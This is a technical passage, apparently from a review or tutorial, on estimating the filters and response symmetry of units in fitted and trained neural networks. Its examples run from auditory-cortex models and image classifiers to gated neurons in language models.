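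### Local filters in models of the auditory cortex

Neuroscientists have used fitted networks in this way to study hearing. In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) recorded from electrodes in the brains of five patients awaiting epilepsy surgery while the patients listened to 30 minutes of stories. For each of 97 sites that responded to speech, the researchers trained a convolutional network to predict the activity from the last 400 milliseconds of the *spectrogram*, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The network predicted held-out responses better than a linear model at 87 sites, by an average of 0.10 in variance explained after correction for neural noise.

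To see what the networks had learned, they computed a separate linear filter for each moment of sound. In a ReLU network this takes three steps:

1. Run the sound through the network and note which ReLUs are active.
2. Remove the inactive ones and replace each active one with a straight connection.
3. Multiply the remaining weight matrices together.

The filter is the gradient of the network's prediction at a given input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the filter describes the network exactly, apart from a constant, until the input changes enough to switch a ReLU on or off.

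Keshishian and colleagues then arranged all the filters for a site as the columns of a matrix D and examined its singular values. If T is the number of moments, DDᵀ/T is the AGOP, so the squared singular values of D are T times the eigenvalues of the AGOP. Slowly declining singular values mean that the filter takes many different shapes. The sum of the normalised singular values averaged 59.7 in the superior temporal gyrus, a later stage of processing, and 41.0 in Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex. This sum correlated with the network's advantage over the linear model (r = 0.66).

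The filters changed in three ways. At some sites, only the filter's strength varied. At others, the filter stayed tuned to the same sound feature while its delay grew from one moment to the next, as if the site held on to the feature. At a third group of sites, the filter's shape changed. A one-filter model can reproduce only the first kind of change.

Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*, turned such filters into a complete model with a few dimensions. They recorded from the auditory cortex of four awake ferrets while playing thousands of short natural sounds, and fitted a four-layer network to the neurons at each recording site. For each neuron, they applied principal component analysis to the local filters and kept enough components to explain 90% of the filters' variance. They needed an average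 of seven components, although each filter spanned 800 combinations of frequency and delay. They then trained a small new network that received only the projections of the sound onto those components.

| Model | Median correlation with held-out responses, corrected for noise |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear, one filter | 0.435 |
| Subspace model | 0.633 |
| Full convolutional network | 0.650 |

The subspace model closed about 92% of the gap between the one-filter model and the full network. The full network's advantage therefore comes mostly from combining a few projections nonlinearly. A quadratic formula in the same projections did better than the one-filter model but worse than the subspace model, so the interactions are not merely quadratic.

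With so few dimensions, Wingert and colleagues could plot each neuron's response against one projection, or as a surface over two. They scored each curve's symmetry as 1 − |Σ slopes| / Σ |slopes|, with a negative sign for curves that peak in the middle. ReLU(z) scores 0 and |z| scores 1. Along the first component, scores near 0 were the most common. Along the others, most curves were symmetric and fell off on both sides, as expected from suppression. The one-filter model did worst on neurons with a symmetric first curve, and the convolutional network improved on it most for those neurons.

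The researchers' cut-off of 0.3 classes some units with very uneven responses as symmetric. A unit with slope 1 for positive projections and −0.2 for negative ones scores about 0.33, so it would count as symmetric despite responding five times as strongly on one side. The choice of centre is also unusual. Spectrogram values range from 0 to 1, so the negative of a sound's spectrogram isn't a valid spectrogram, and the score instead compares different sounds with opposite projections.

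Anyone who repeats the analysis on a network unit should check whether the software subtracts the mean before computing the components, as principal component analysis normally does. For local filters, this removes the mean gradient, so a purely linear unit, whose gradient never changes, would seem to have no relevant direction. Taking eigenvectors of the AGOP avoids this problem. Wingert, Parida and colleagues released their recordings and scripts for measuring and plotting the subspaces in January 2026, while their paper, *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits* (2026), was in press at *Nature Neuroscience*.

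Both studies describe fitted models, which can predict responses accurately and still have the wrong gradient. Keshishian and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks per site, leaving a different twentieth of the data out of each, and set a filter entry to zero unless its sign agreed in at least 19 of them. They also say that their method doesn't work for networks with recurrent connections. Recurrence improved predictions by only 1% to 3% in their data, but Rançon, Masquelier and Cottereau (2025), in *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses*, found that recurrent models significantly outperformed earlier methods across eight data sets. Neither problem arises for a feedforward unit in an artificial network, because its gradient is exact.

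### Reading a quadratic formula from the weights

Some layers are simple enough to describe without running any inputs through them. A *bilinear layer* has no activation function. Each hidden neuron multiplies two weighted sums, (a·x)(b·x), and a unit in the next layer adds up the products with weights uᵢ:

y = Σ uᵢ (aᵢ·x)(bᵢ·x) = xᵀQx

where Q = ½ Σ uᵢ (aᵢbᵢᵀ + bᵢaᵢᵀ). If the eigenvectors of Q are q₁, q₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

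y = Σ λⱼ (qⱼ·x)²

This is the unit's complete response function. Positive eigenvalues mark excitatory directions, and negative ones mark suppressive directions. For example, the product z₁z₂ has eigenvalues ½ and −½. It rises along (1, 1), where both projections have the same sign, and falls along (1, −1).

Under white noise, the activation-weighted matrix M converges to 2Q, so the weights give this matrix without the sampling error of the covariance method. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ contributes 2λⱼ² to the variance, so the eigenvalues show how many eigenvectors are worth keeping. With eigenvalues of 3, −1 and 0.2, the first eigenvector accounts for about 90% of the variance.

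Every such unit gives the same response to x and −x. Bias terms change this, because (a·x + α)(b·x + β) contains the odd linear term βa·x + αb·x. Stacking layers creates a more serious difficulty, because two bilinear layers give a polynomial of degree four. For 784 pixels, this polynomial has about 16 billion coefficients, and no ordinary eigenvector calculation applies to it.

Most networks have activation functions, so a quadratic formula can only approximate them. For a ReLU layer with Gaussian inputs, there is still a formula for the best approximation. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum

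y = Σ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and the inputs are white noise of variance one. Let βᵢ = bᵢ/|wᵢ| be each neuron's bias relative to the length of its weight vector. Write Φ(β) for the probability that a standard normal number is below β, and φ(β) for the height of the bell curve at β. The quadratic formula with the smallest mean squared error is c + v·x + xᵀQx, with

v = Σ uᵢ Φ(βᵢ) wᵢ

Q = ½ Σ uᵢ φ(βᵢ) wᵢwᵢᵀ / |wᵢ|

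and a constant c that makes the means agree. The derivation uses the Hermite expansion from earlier. The best quadratic approximation of a sum is the sum of the best approximations of its terms, and for each neuron that is the expansion up to degree two. The vector v is the limit that the activation-weighted average would reach with unlimited noise images, and 2Q is the limit of M.

For example, the two second-layer neurons from the first section both receive ReLU(k·x) and ReLU(−k·x), where k has length one. If both weights are +1, the linear terms cancel and the formula approximates the sum |z| as 0.40 + 0.40z², which explains 88% of its variance. If the second weight is −1, the quadratic terms cancel and the formula gives the exact sum, z. A few sums over the weights are therefore enough to tell the symmetric unit from the asymmetric one. If the unit then applies its own ReLU, the formula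 describes only the weighted sum before that ReLU.

The approximation is good for neurons that are active about half of the time, explaining 97% of the variance of ReLU(z). For the rarely active ReLU(z − 2), it explains only 35%, because a parabola can't stay flat and then turn sharply upwards. Deeper in a network, the layer's inputs aren't Gaussian, so the formula isn't guaranteed to give the best approximation.

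### Silent units and missing curvature

A ReLU unit has a gradient of zero at every input that leaves it inactive. For ReLU(z − 2), the gradient is zero at 97.7% of white-noise inputs. If a unit is active for one input in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 10,000 inputs includes none that activate it, and the AGOP is then a matrix of zeros. Gradients can also miss part of a response. In the earlier unit ReLU(k₁·x) + ReLU(k₂·x − 3), no gradient contains any contribution from k₂ unless the sample includes an input with k₂·x > 3.

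Choosing inputs that activate the unit solves the problem, but the AGOP then describes the unit only on those inputs. The weighted sum just before the final ReLU usually has a nonzero gradient even when the unit is silent, so the researcher can differentiate that instead. The AGOP then describes the weighted sum rather than the activation. In a deep unit, it may include directions that affect the sum only when the sum is negative and so never affect the activation.

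Second derivatives fail more completely, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its Hessian is zero everywhere except at the creases, where it doesn't exist. Averaging the Hessians at a million random inputs gives zero for both ReLU(z) and |z|. The activation-weighted covariance gives 0.40 and 0.80 along their filters, because it measures the change in slope across the crease.

First derivatives are enough to recover this curvature if the inputs are white noise. Integrating by parts once gives

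E[∇f(x) xᵀ] = E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)]

The right-hand side is the limit of M, and a researcher can estimate the left-hand side from gradients and inputs alone. This estimate is also less noisy than M. For a unit with one filter, each column of the estimated matrix is an exact multiple of k, regardless of the number of inputs, whereas M contains noise in every direction. If a network's activation functions are smooth, its Hessians are informative, and a researcher can average the second derivatives directly.

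## What has been found in image networks?

Borji and Lin applied the activation-weighted average to trained image classifiers, first to a network's final outputs and then to single neurons. The results for the final outputs measure how much of a classifier's behaviour a simple average captures.

### Templates from a million noise images

They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then gave it a million white-noise images of 28 × 28 pixels. The network assigns every image, even noise, to one of the ten digits. The average of the noise images it classified as 3 is a *template* for 3. Apart from its scale, this template is the activation-weighted average of a unit that outputs 1 when the network answers 3 and 0 otherwise.

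The templates for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise by eye. To test how much information the templates contained, Borji and Lin used them as a classifier. They multiplied each test digit by each of the ten templates, pixel by pixel, and chose the digit whose template gave the largest sum. This classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the same procedure classified 23.7% correctly, and the templates did not look like the objects.

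The network itself gets 99.2%, so it is tempting to conclude that a first-order (linear) description captures very little of it. But Borji and Lin also ran three comparisons on MNIST that make the low figure harder to interpret:

| Source of the ten templates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise images sorted by the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise images sorted by logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
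| Weights of logistic regression | 83.8% |

Logistic regression computes one weighted sum per digit and chooses the digit with the largest, so it is linear up to that final choice. Its weights reach 83.8% accuracy, but the templates recovered from its responses to noise reach only 47.6%. Much of the loss therefore comes from the method. A noise image is classified as a 3 only if the sum for 3 is the largest, so the template for 3 contains the weights for 3 minus a mixture of the weights for the other digits.

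Another problem is that the network may assign very few noise images to some classes. In a run on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, it put 484,047 of a million noise images into one class and three into another, and an average of three noise images is almost pure noise.

The 25.8% figure shows that an average over noise is a poor guide to how the network responds to real digits. The template reflects the network's slopes around noise images, which can be quite different from its slopes around digits. Another linear description of these digits could therefore do better than 25.8%.

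Borji and Lin also tried noise built from small striped patches, which gave it some of the structure of the training images. Accuracy rose to 35.5% on MNIST but fell to 21.7% on CIFAR-10. When the noise came from a generator they had briefly trained on digits, about 100 images were enough to produce recognisable templates. The templates' resemblance to digits means less in that case, because any classifier that sorts faint digits with some success will produce averages that look like digits.

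The method did much worse on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The best result was 0.18%, against 0.1% by chance, and that network assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes. The noise images were 32 × 32 pixels, although the networks had been trained on 224 × 224 images.

Templates were more useful for finding a planted fault. Borji and Lin added a small cross to the corner of half the training images of 0 and relabelled those images as 1. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified every 0 with the cross as 1. The templates showed a strong mark where the cross had been, while the average gradient of the network's error showed only a slight one. This kind of fault is easy to detect by averaging because the cross always has the same position and sign.

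### First-layer filters and the switch to tanh

For single neurons, Borji and Lin again used a million noise images. They compared pictures of the averages for first-layer neurons with pictures of the trained weights and called the two "exactly the same", but they gave no similarity score.

Theory predicts this match because a first-layer neuron has one filter, and in the MNIST network that filter has only 25 weights. With a million Gaussian noise images, the average for a ReLU neuron should be within about 0.3 degrees of the true filter. The result is a useful check that the procedure works, but anyone can read first-layer weights directly. In deeper layers, where the estimates would be more informative, a neuron has no single set of pixel weights to compare them with.

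In the CIFAR-10 network, some ReLU filters output zero for the noise, so Borji and Lin replaced ReLU in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. This gives every neuron a nonzero output, but it also changes the response functions they wanted to measure. The symmetric unit from the first section adds ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) to get |z|. With tanh, the same weights give tanh(z) + tanh(−z), which is zero for every image, so the switch can remove the symmetric responses that an average already misses. Recording each neuron's weighted sum before its ReLU would have avoided most of the zeros without changing the network.

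Borji and Lin left covariance to later work.

### Covariance in the middle of VGG16

*Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021) used both estimators, the activation-weighted average and the activation-weighted covariance, to estimate the receptive fields of all the convolutional units in VGG16. VGG16 is an image classifier from 2014 with 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. The study also used gratings to measure each unit's tuning to orientation and spatial frequency (how fine the stripes are), and natural images to measure its preference for image categories. In blocks 3 and 4, the covariance recovered receptive fields that predicted what the units were selective for.

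This is better evidence than a match with first-layer weights, because it checks the recovered structure against a separate measurement of deep units. It also agrees with the theory of symmetric responses, and VGG16's architecture could plausibly produce such responses.

Between blocks, VGG16 uses *max pooling*, which keeps the largest activation in each 2 × 2 square of positions. Suppose a ReLU filter responds to a striped grating. Shifting the grating by half a cycle inverts it, so if one copy of the filter passes z to its ReLU, a copy half a cycle away passes −z. The larger of ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) is |z|, so pooling can make the response to gratings symmetric even if the network has no filters of opposite sign. Units in block 3 come after two rounds of pooling and units in block 4 after three, so many of them may respond to gratings regardless of phase. Such responses would show up in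 the covariance but not in the average.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* supports this explanation. It describes a search for sets of images that all activate a unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. In VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, some units in early layers were almost perfectly invariant to phase.

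Block 5 may be harder because estimating the covariance takes so many noise images. The table shows how many the last layer of each block would need under the rule of thumb of 100 spikes per dimension, with one noise image in place of each spike. The patch sizes follow from VGG16's architecture.

| Block | Patch that affects the unit | Dimensions in colour | Noise images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
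| 1 | 5 × 5 | 75 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 14 × 14 | 588 | 58,800 |
| 3 | 40 × 40 | 4,800 | 480,000 |
| 4 | 92 × 92 | 25,392 | 2.5 million |
| 5 | 196 × 196 | 115,248 | 11.5 million |

Deep units may also have less orientation tuning to predict. *Prune and distill* (2022) measured how much information single VGG-16 units carry about the orientation of an edge in their patch. This information peaked and then dropped sharply in deeper layers, to below the level in an untrained copy of the network. Information about contrast was similarly higher in the first layers than in untrained units, and later layers discarded it. The study left out the first two layers when measuring orientation because their patches are too small to define an edge's angle well.

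The comparison with an untrained network shows that training causes the early rise in orientation information and that the later loss is greater than the architecture alone produces.

Shiraishi (2022), in *Is deep neural networks useful for understanding visual perception?*, also applied reverse correlation to VGG-16, because receptive fields in the higher visual areas of humans and animals are hard to estimate and a network might serve as a substitute subject.

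### Units trained to change slowly

The clearest examples of symmetric units come from networks where the response function is a known formula. Berkes and Wiskott trained such a network by slow feature analysis on short films made by shifting, rotating and zooming a small window over natural photographs. They scaled each frame to 16 × 16 pixels, compressed it to 50 numbers and looked for quadratic functions of those numbers whose outputs changed as slowly as possible.

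Optimising for slowly changing outputs favours symmetric units. As stripes drift across the window, a single filter's output swings between positive and negative, while the sum of the squared outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart hardly changes.

One of their examples, Unit 4, behaves this way. Its linear term is small and looks unstructured. The first two eigenvectors of its quadratic term are striped patches with the same orientation, a quarter of a cycle apart, with nearly equal eigenvalues (6.56 and 6.54). The unit therefore responds almost equally to every phase of the stripes, as the energy model does. The two most negative eigenvalues, −5.00 and −4.96, belong to striped patches at right angles to the first pair, so stripes in that direction suppress the unit.

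But Unit 4 is far from a pure energy model. The next two positive eigenvalues are 4.72 and 4.64. Going by the ten eigenvalues that Berkes and Wiskott show, the leading pair would account for at most 37% of the quadratic term's variance under white noise. They found the remaining eigenvectors hard to interpret directly, although some also strongly affect the output.

Another example, Unit 28, responds to vertical edges in the bottom half of its window, while vertical edges in the top half suppress it. A long edge that crosses both halves has only a weak effect. Neuroscientists call this *end-inhibition*, and a single filter with a symmetric curve can't produce it.

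These units are quadratic by design, so their formulas are exact and can be obtained without noise images. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) used the covariance on a different kind of self-taught network, a model of the visual cortex that learns by prediction and compression. The paper showed 500,000 random colour frames of 10 × 10 pixels to units in a layer named after complex cells. Each of the four example units had several excitatory directions, with similar preferences but different phases, and several suppressive ones. The paper concluded that the units were truly complex.

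Several excitatory directions are not enough for that conclusion. The unit ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with perpendicular filters, has two equal eigenvalues of 0.40 and no others, the same pattern as the energy model z₁² + z₂², yet it outputs zero when both projections are negative. The average has a length of 0.71 for the first unit and zero for the second, so it distinguishes them. The study did not remove the average before computing the covariance, so the directions it found could include filters with an asymmetric response.

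### What least-activating images add

Comparing a unit's most-activating and least-activating inputs can show whether its response is symmetric, provided both inputs are the same distance from grey. For a linear unit, the least-activating input is the negative of the most-activating one. For a purely quadratic unit, the most-activating input and its negative produce the same maximum response, and the least-activating input is a different one.

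Berkes and Wiskott computed the inputs that activated each of their units most and least. The most-activating input was almost always a striped patch. The least-activating input was usually structured too, often another striped patch, which they took as a sign that inhibition plays an important role. They also warned that the most-activating input can be unlike anything the unit normally receives. One symptom is that the unit's output for that input is far outside its usual range.

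The simplest approach is to sort photographs by how strongly they activate a unit and look at both ends of the list. *top n script* (Fu, 2022) provides code that does this for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, searching 50,000 images for the patches that activate each convolutional unit most and least. For a ReLU unit, the sorting has to use the weighted sum before the ReLU. After the ReLU, all the images that don't activate the unit are tied at zero, so the choice among them would be arbitrary.

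Photographs are a weaker test than exact negatives. The negative of the pattern that excites a unit most may be rare in photographs, so it may be missing from the bottom of the list even if the unit is linear. Images at the bottom of the list are also ambiguous, because a pattern can lower the sum either by resembling the negative of an excitatory filter or by driving a suppressive one.

### Opposite-sign filters

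Later units can add or subtract the pairs of opposite filters in AlexNet's first layer. If a later unit gives the two members of a pair weights u₁ and u₂, their contribution is

u₁ ReLU(z) + u₂ ReLU(−z) = ½(u₁ − u₂) z + ½(u₁ + u₂) |z|

The first term is odd and the second is even, so their shares of the variance under white noise can be calculated from the weights alone. In an untrained network, with independent random weights that average zero, the odd terms make up 73% of the variance, as for a single ReLU. If training had produced a correlation of 0.5 between u₁ and u₂, that share would fall to 48%. A negative correlation would mean that later units mostly subtract one member of the pair from the other, which restores the signed projection z. Counting the opposite pairs in a layer can't distinguish these outcomes.

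The test applies only where one unit receives the outputs of both filters at the same position. In a convolutional network, a unit can also combine them at neighbouring positions, and the formula does not hold if there is max pooling between the layers. A paired-input test on the later unit works in those cases.

### Tuning curves and the inferotemporal cortex

Many comparisons between networks and brains use *tuning curves*, which plot a unit's activation against a property of the stimulus, such as an object's angle or size. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compared the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with published recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system where neurons respond to objects.

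| Property | Inferotemporal neurons | Network units |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a wire-like object | Mostly one narrow peak | Mostly several peaks, often broad |
| Range of sizes that gives at least half the peak response | Most often about 1.5 octaves | Most often about 1 octave in AlexNet |
| Same preferred size for different shapes | Yes, in a standard example | Only in a small minority |
| Half of the shape hidden | Weaker response, same preferences | Almost no response in VGG-16 |

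An octave is a doubling of size. The networks resembled the neurons more closely in their tolerance of changes in position.

A response curve shows how a unit's output changes with the projection onto a filter, while a tuning curve shows how it changes as an object rotates. Rotation moves the image along a winding path through input space, and the projection onto a filter can rise and fall several times along the way. For instance, a ReLU unit whose filter matches a plain rod has two peaks per full turn, because the rod looks the same after half a turn. Several peaks in a tuning curve therefore don't show that the unit has several filters or a response curve with several humps.

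Tripp's rotation curves also come from a selected group, the first ten units in each layer whose activation exceeded 2 at some angle. The curves illustrate typical shapes but don't show what proportion of units has each shape.

The third-last layer of AlexNet had several fairly narrow curves that resembled those of neurons, except that they had two peaks. Tripp suggested that the two peaks might come from training on mirrored copies of the images. Farzmahdi and Golan (2023) later studied units that respond alike to mirrored views, such as a head turned left and the same head turned right. These units emerged in the fully connected layers of networks trained to recognise objects, even when the training set contained no faces.

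The proposed explanation for equal responses to left and right profiles has two steps. Learning to tell apart objects with matching left and right halves produces intermediate layers in which mirroring the input mirrors the pattern of activations. A later unit that pools over a large enough part of that pattern then gives the same output for the original and mirrored inputs. This symmetry under reflection of the image is separate from symmetry under a change of sign. A unit can respond equally to a left and a right profile and still not respond to a photographic negative of either.

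### Models of the mouse visual cortex

More recent studies have examined networks that predict the activity of recorded neurons. *V1T* (2023) estimated receptive fields for two such models of the mouse visual cortex, a convolutional network and a *vision transformer*, which splits an image into patches and combines information from all of them. Each model had one output for each of the 8,372 neurons recorded in one mouse. For each output, the study summed 500,000 noise images of 36 × 64 pixels, each weighted by the activation it produced, and fitted a bell-shaped surface to the absolute values of the sum. The fits gave the positions and sizes of the receptive fields, though some fits were poor.

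One possible cause of the bad fits is a nearly symmetric response. Another is that the study subtracted the mean of each finished map but did not centre the activations. Without centring, the map for the earlier example, ReLU(z) + 10, would contain more noise than signal. Too few images is an unlikely cause, because with 2,304 pixels and 500,000 images, the estimate for a ReLU-like output should be within about 6 degrees of the true filter.

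*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* measured tuning inside such models. It trained eight networks with different visual encoders on recordings from three freely moving mice, then tested each encoder on gratings with 16 orientations, 16 phases and 8 spatial frequencies. Most of the models had moderate orientation selectivity, with an average index of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and responded most strongly to coarse stripes. Both findings broadly matched recordings from mice.

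Models that predicted the neurons' activity about equally well could still differ internally. For two of the encoders, the correlations between predicted and recorded activity were 0.527 and 0.533, but a linear classifier correctly identified a grating's orientation 78% of the time from the first encoder's outputs and 61% of the time from the second's. The tuning of these internal units therefore depends on the particular model, and accurate predictions don't show that the mouse's brain has the same tuning.

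The study's signed versions of the usual tuning measures still treat an output and its negative differently. The orientation index first subtracts the lowest response, so a unit that responds to only one of the 16 orientations scores 1, while a unit suppressed by only one scores 0.07. Yet most of the encoders end in a linear layer, so reversing the signs of an output and the weights applied to it doesn't change the model's predictions. The preferred spatial frequency has a similar flaw because it is the frequency with the highest response, which for a suppressed unit is the one that suppresses it least.

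The study's F1/F0 ratio has the baseline problem described earlier. It divides by the size of the mean response without first subtracting the response to plain grey, so it depends on a constant that the next layer's bias could cancel exactly.

The paired-input test avoids both problems and can use the study's existing gratings. Their 16 phases form eight pairs of exact negatives, and changing the sign or adding a constant does not affect the correlation across the pairs.

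## Does the approach work for language-model units?

The image studies used inputs that a researcher can fill with noise or turn into a photographic negative. A language model's input is a list of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A researcher can string random tokens together but cannot change the token "cat" by a small amount, and no sentence has an exact negative. Even sentences with opposite meanings, such as "The film was good" and "The film was not good", can share most of their tokens.

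Adding, averaging and reversing inputs only make sense for the vectors inside the model. The usual choice is the *residual stream*, a vector for each token that every layer adds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer contains an MLP block, which processes one token's vector at a time. For the neurons in that block, x is the block's input vector.

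A neuron has a short, exact formula in terms of its own block's input. If we instead write it as a function of the residual stream several layers earlier, it also depends on the vectors of the preceding tokens, because the layers in between mix information between positions. With 100 tokens, that input has 409,600 dimensions.

### What normalisation does to x and −x

The model normalises each vector before it enters the block. One common method divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Another, *layer normalisation*, first subtracts the mean of the entries. Both then multiply each entry by a learned number, which we can treat as part of the neuron's weights.

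If normalisation maps x to v, it maps −x to −v. Some versions of layer normalisation then add a learned bias vector b, so the results are v + b and −v + b, which are symmetric about b instead of zero.

Normalisation removes a vector's length, so x and 2x give the same result. A language model therefore has no equivalent of image contrast, and a researcher can't trace a response curve by scaling up the input. All the normalised vectors lie on a sphere, with a radius of 64 for 4,096 entries, so raising the projection onto one direction shrinks the rest of the vector. The effect is small at first, with a move from 0 to 10 shrinking the rest by 1.2%.

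The mirror-image proofs for the average and the covariance require only that the inputs cover the sphere evenly. White noise does this after normalisation, but vectors from real text do not. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, ran encyclopedia text through several language models and found neurons whose projections had several humps instead of one bell curve. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) measured the range of neuron activations in each layer. In the older language models GPT-2 and BERT, the layer with the widest range had 9 to 12 times the median, while no layer in four image models exceeded 4 times the median.

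The negative of a real vector may also be unlike any vector that text produces. Reflecting about the mean of the real vectors instead of zero doesn't solve this, because the reflected point generally lies off the sphere.

### Gated neurons

Many current language models use *gated* neurons, which have two input weight vectors instead of one. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with a gated design called SwiGLU. If z₁ is the projection onto the gate weights and z₂ is the projection onto the other input weights, the activation is

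f(x) = Swish(z₁) · z₂, where Swish(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Swish resembles a smoothed ReLU, but it is negative for t < 0, with a minimum of −0.28 near t = −1.28. GEGLU, another gated design, replaces Swish with GELU(t) = tΦ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A gated neuron is therefore an exact linear-nonlinear model with two filters, and its activation can have either sign. The table compares it with a purely bilinear neuron, which multiplies the two projections.

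| Gate projection z₁ | Input projection z₂ | Bilinear | SwiGLU | GEGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.52 | 3.91 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −3.52 | −3.91 |
| −2 | 2 | −4 | −0.48 | −0.09 |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Replacing x with −x flips both projections. The bilinear product stays at 4, but the SwiGLU activation falls from 3.52 to 0.48. The sign never changes, and the ratio has a simple formula:

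f(x) / f(−x) = e^z₁

The two activations differ by about 10% at a gate projection of 0.1, so the neuron is nearly symmetric there, but they differ by a factor of 148 at a projection of 5.

The even and odd parts are equally simple. Since 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) equals ½ + ½ tanh(t/2),

even part = ½ z₁z₂

odd part = ½ z₁z₂ tanh(z₁/2)

The even part of a SwiGLU neuron's response is half of the bilinear product, as it is for GEGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) uses a split between responses at x and −x as one step in recovering the weights of a gated block. For white-noise inputs and perpendicular weight vectors of length one, the odd part of a SwiGLU neuron's response accounts for 30% of the variance. Increasing the length of the gate weight vector raises this share towards 50%.

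Gated neurons in trained language models tend to have two distinct filters. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 language models and found that the gate and input weights were close to perpendicular for most neurons.

Perpendicular weight vectors can still respond to the same concept. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this *double checking*. If both weight vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would be strongly active across half of the plane. If one is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), strong positive activations require both projections to be positive, which happens in only a quarter of the plane. The opposite quarter, around (−1, −1), gives only weak positive activations because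 of the gate. A bilinear neuron would respond to both quarters equally.

### Would the spike-triggered estimators work?

No one seems to have published an activation-weighted average or covariance for a language-model unit. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) takes a neuroscientific approach to the residual stream, but studies how each entry's values correlate from one layer to the next.

We can calculate what the estimators would find for a SwiGLU neuron with perpendicular weight vectors of length one. Under white noise, the average points along the input weights and has length 0.21. The gate weights don't appear in it, because z₂ is positive as often as it is negative. The covariance matrix M has two nonzero eigenvalues, ½ and −½, whose eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two weight vectors. Together, the two estimators recover the plane spanned by the weight vectors, and the direction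 in that plane perpendicular to the average gives the gate weights.

With 4,096 dimensions, the average would need about 320,000 noise vectors to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the input weights, about six times as many as for a ReLU unit. That is a modest computation, but anyone who can feed noise directly into the block can usually read both weight vectors exactly, so the estimate would only be useful as a check. A researcher could use the estimators to learn something new about how a neuron depends on an earlier layer, but it isn't known whether noise vectors would drive the later layers even roughly as text does.

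The linearity condition is likely to fail for vectors from real text, as it does for photographs, so gradients are safer to use. At every input, the gradient of a gated neuron is a weighted sum of its two weight vectors. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) therefore has no component outside the plane spanned by those vectors, whatever the input distribution.

### Do positive and negative activations respond to different things?

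The block multiplies a gated neuron's output vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts the vector. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both the input weights and the output vector does not change the model, so which activations count as "positive" is arbitrary. Any difference between positive and negative activations is still real, and the gate's sign is not arbitrary.

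One study examined the strongest positive and negative activations of six neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B, an open language model, across 20 million tokens of the model's training data. Activations of one sign were often much larger in magnitude than those of the other, and the larger ones were often easier to interpret.

The most complicated case was neuron 9634 in layer 31, whose output vector points away from forms of the word "again". If its gate and input weights were exact opposites, its activation could never be positive, but their cosine is −0.72 and the neuron often activates positively. Those positive activations tend to fall on punctuation, and the next word is often "meanwhile" or "instead". The strongest negative activations have no obvious connection with "again". Weaker negative activations occur where "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once". There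 the gate projection is slightly negative and the input projection is positive (the third row of the table), so the neuron makes "again" more likely.

This shows that positive and negative activations can differ in one neuron, but not how often they do. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons that they expected to be interpretable, and they acknowledge that they could be accused of cherry-picking. They later built a tool for inspecting more neurons. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which describes the tool, reports that the four sign combinations have quite different functions in some cases.

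To test the negative side of the gate, Kong and colleagues picked the 1% of neurons in each layer of three language models whose gate projections were furthest from a bell curve on real text. They changed only these projections, setting each to zero whenever it was negative. This silences the neuron and removes the cases in the last two rows of the table.

Setting the negative projections of just 2% of neurons to zero doubled the *perplexity* (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. When the researchers instead altered the neurons closest to a bell curve, they had to alter roughly 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen to match the damage from altering the selected 1%.

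The two interventions also damaged different abilities. Altering the 1% sharply reduced the models' preference for the correct sentence in pairs that differ only in whether they are grammatical, while the matched control left that preference largely intact. Llama showed the reverse pattern on eight tests of reasoning and comprehension, where its error rate rose by about 4 percentage points with the 1% altered and about 11 with the control.

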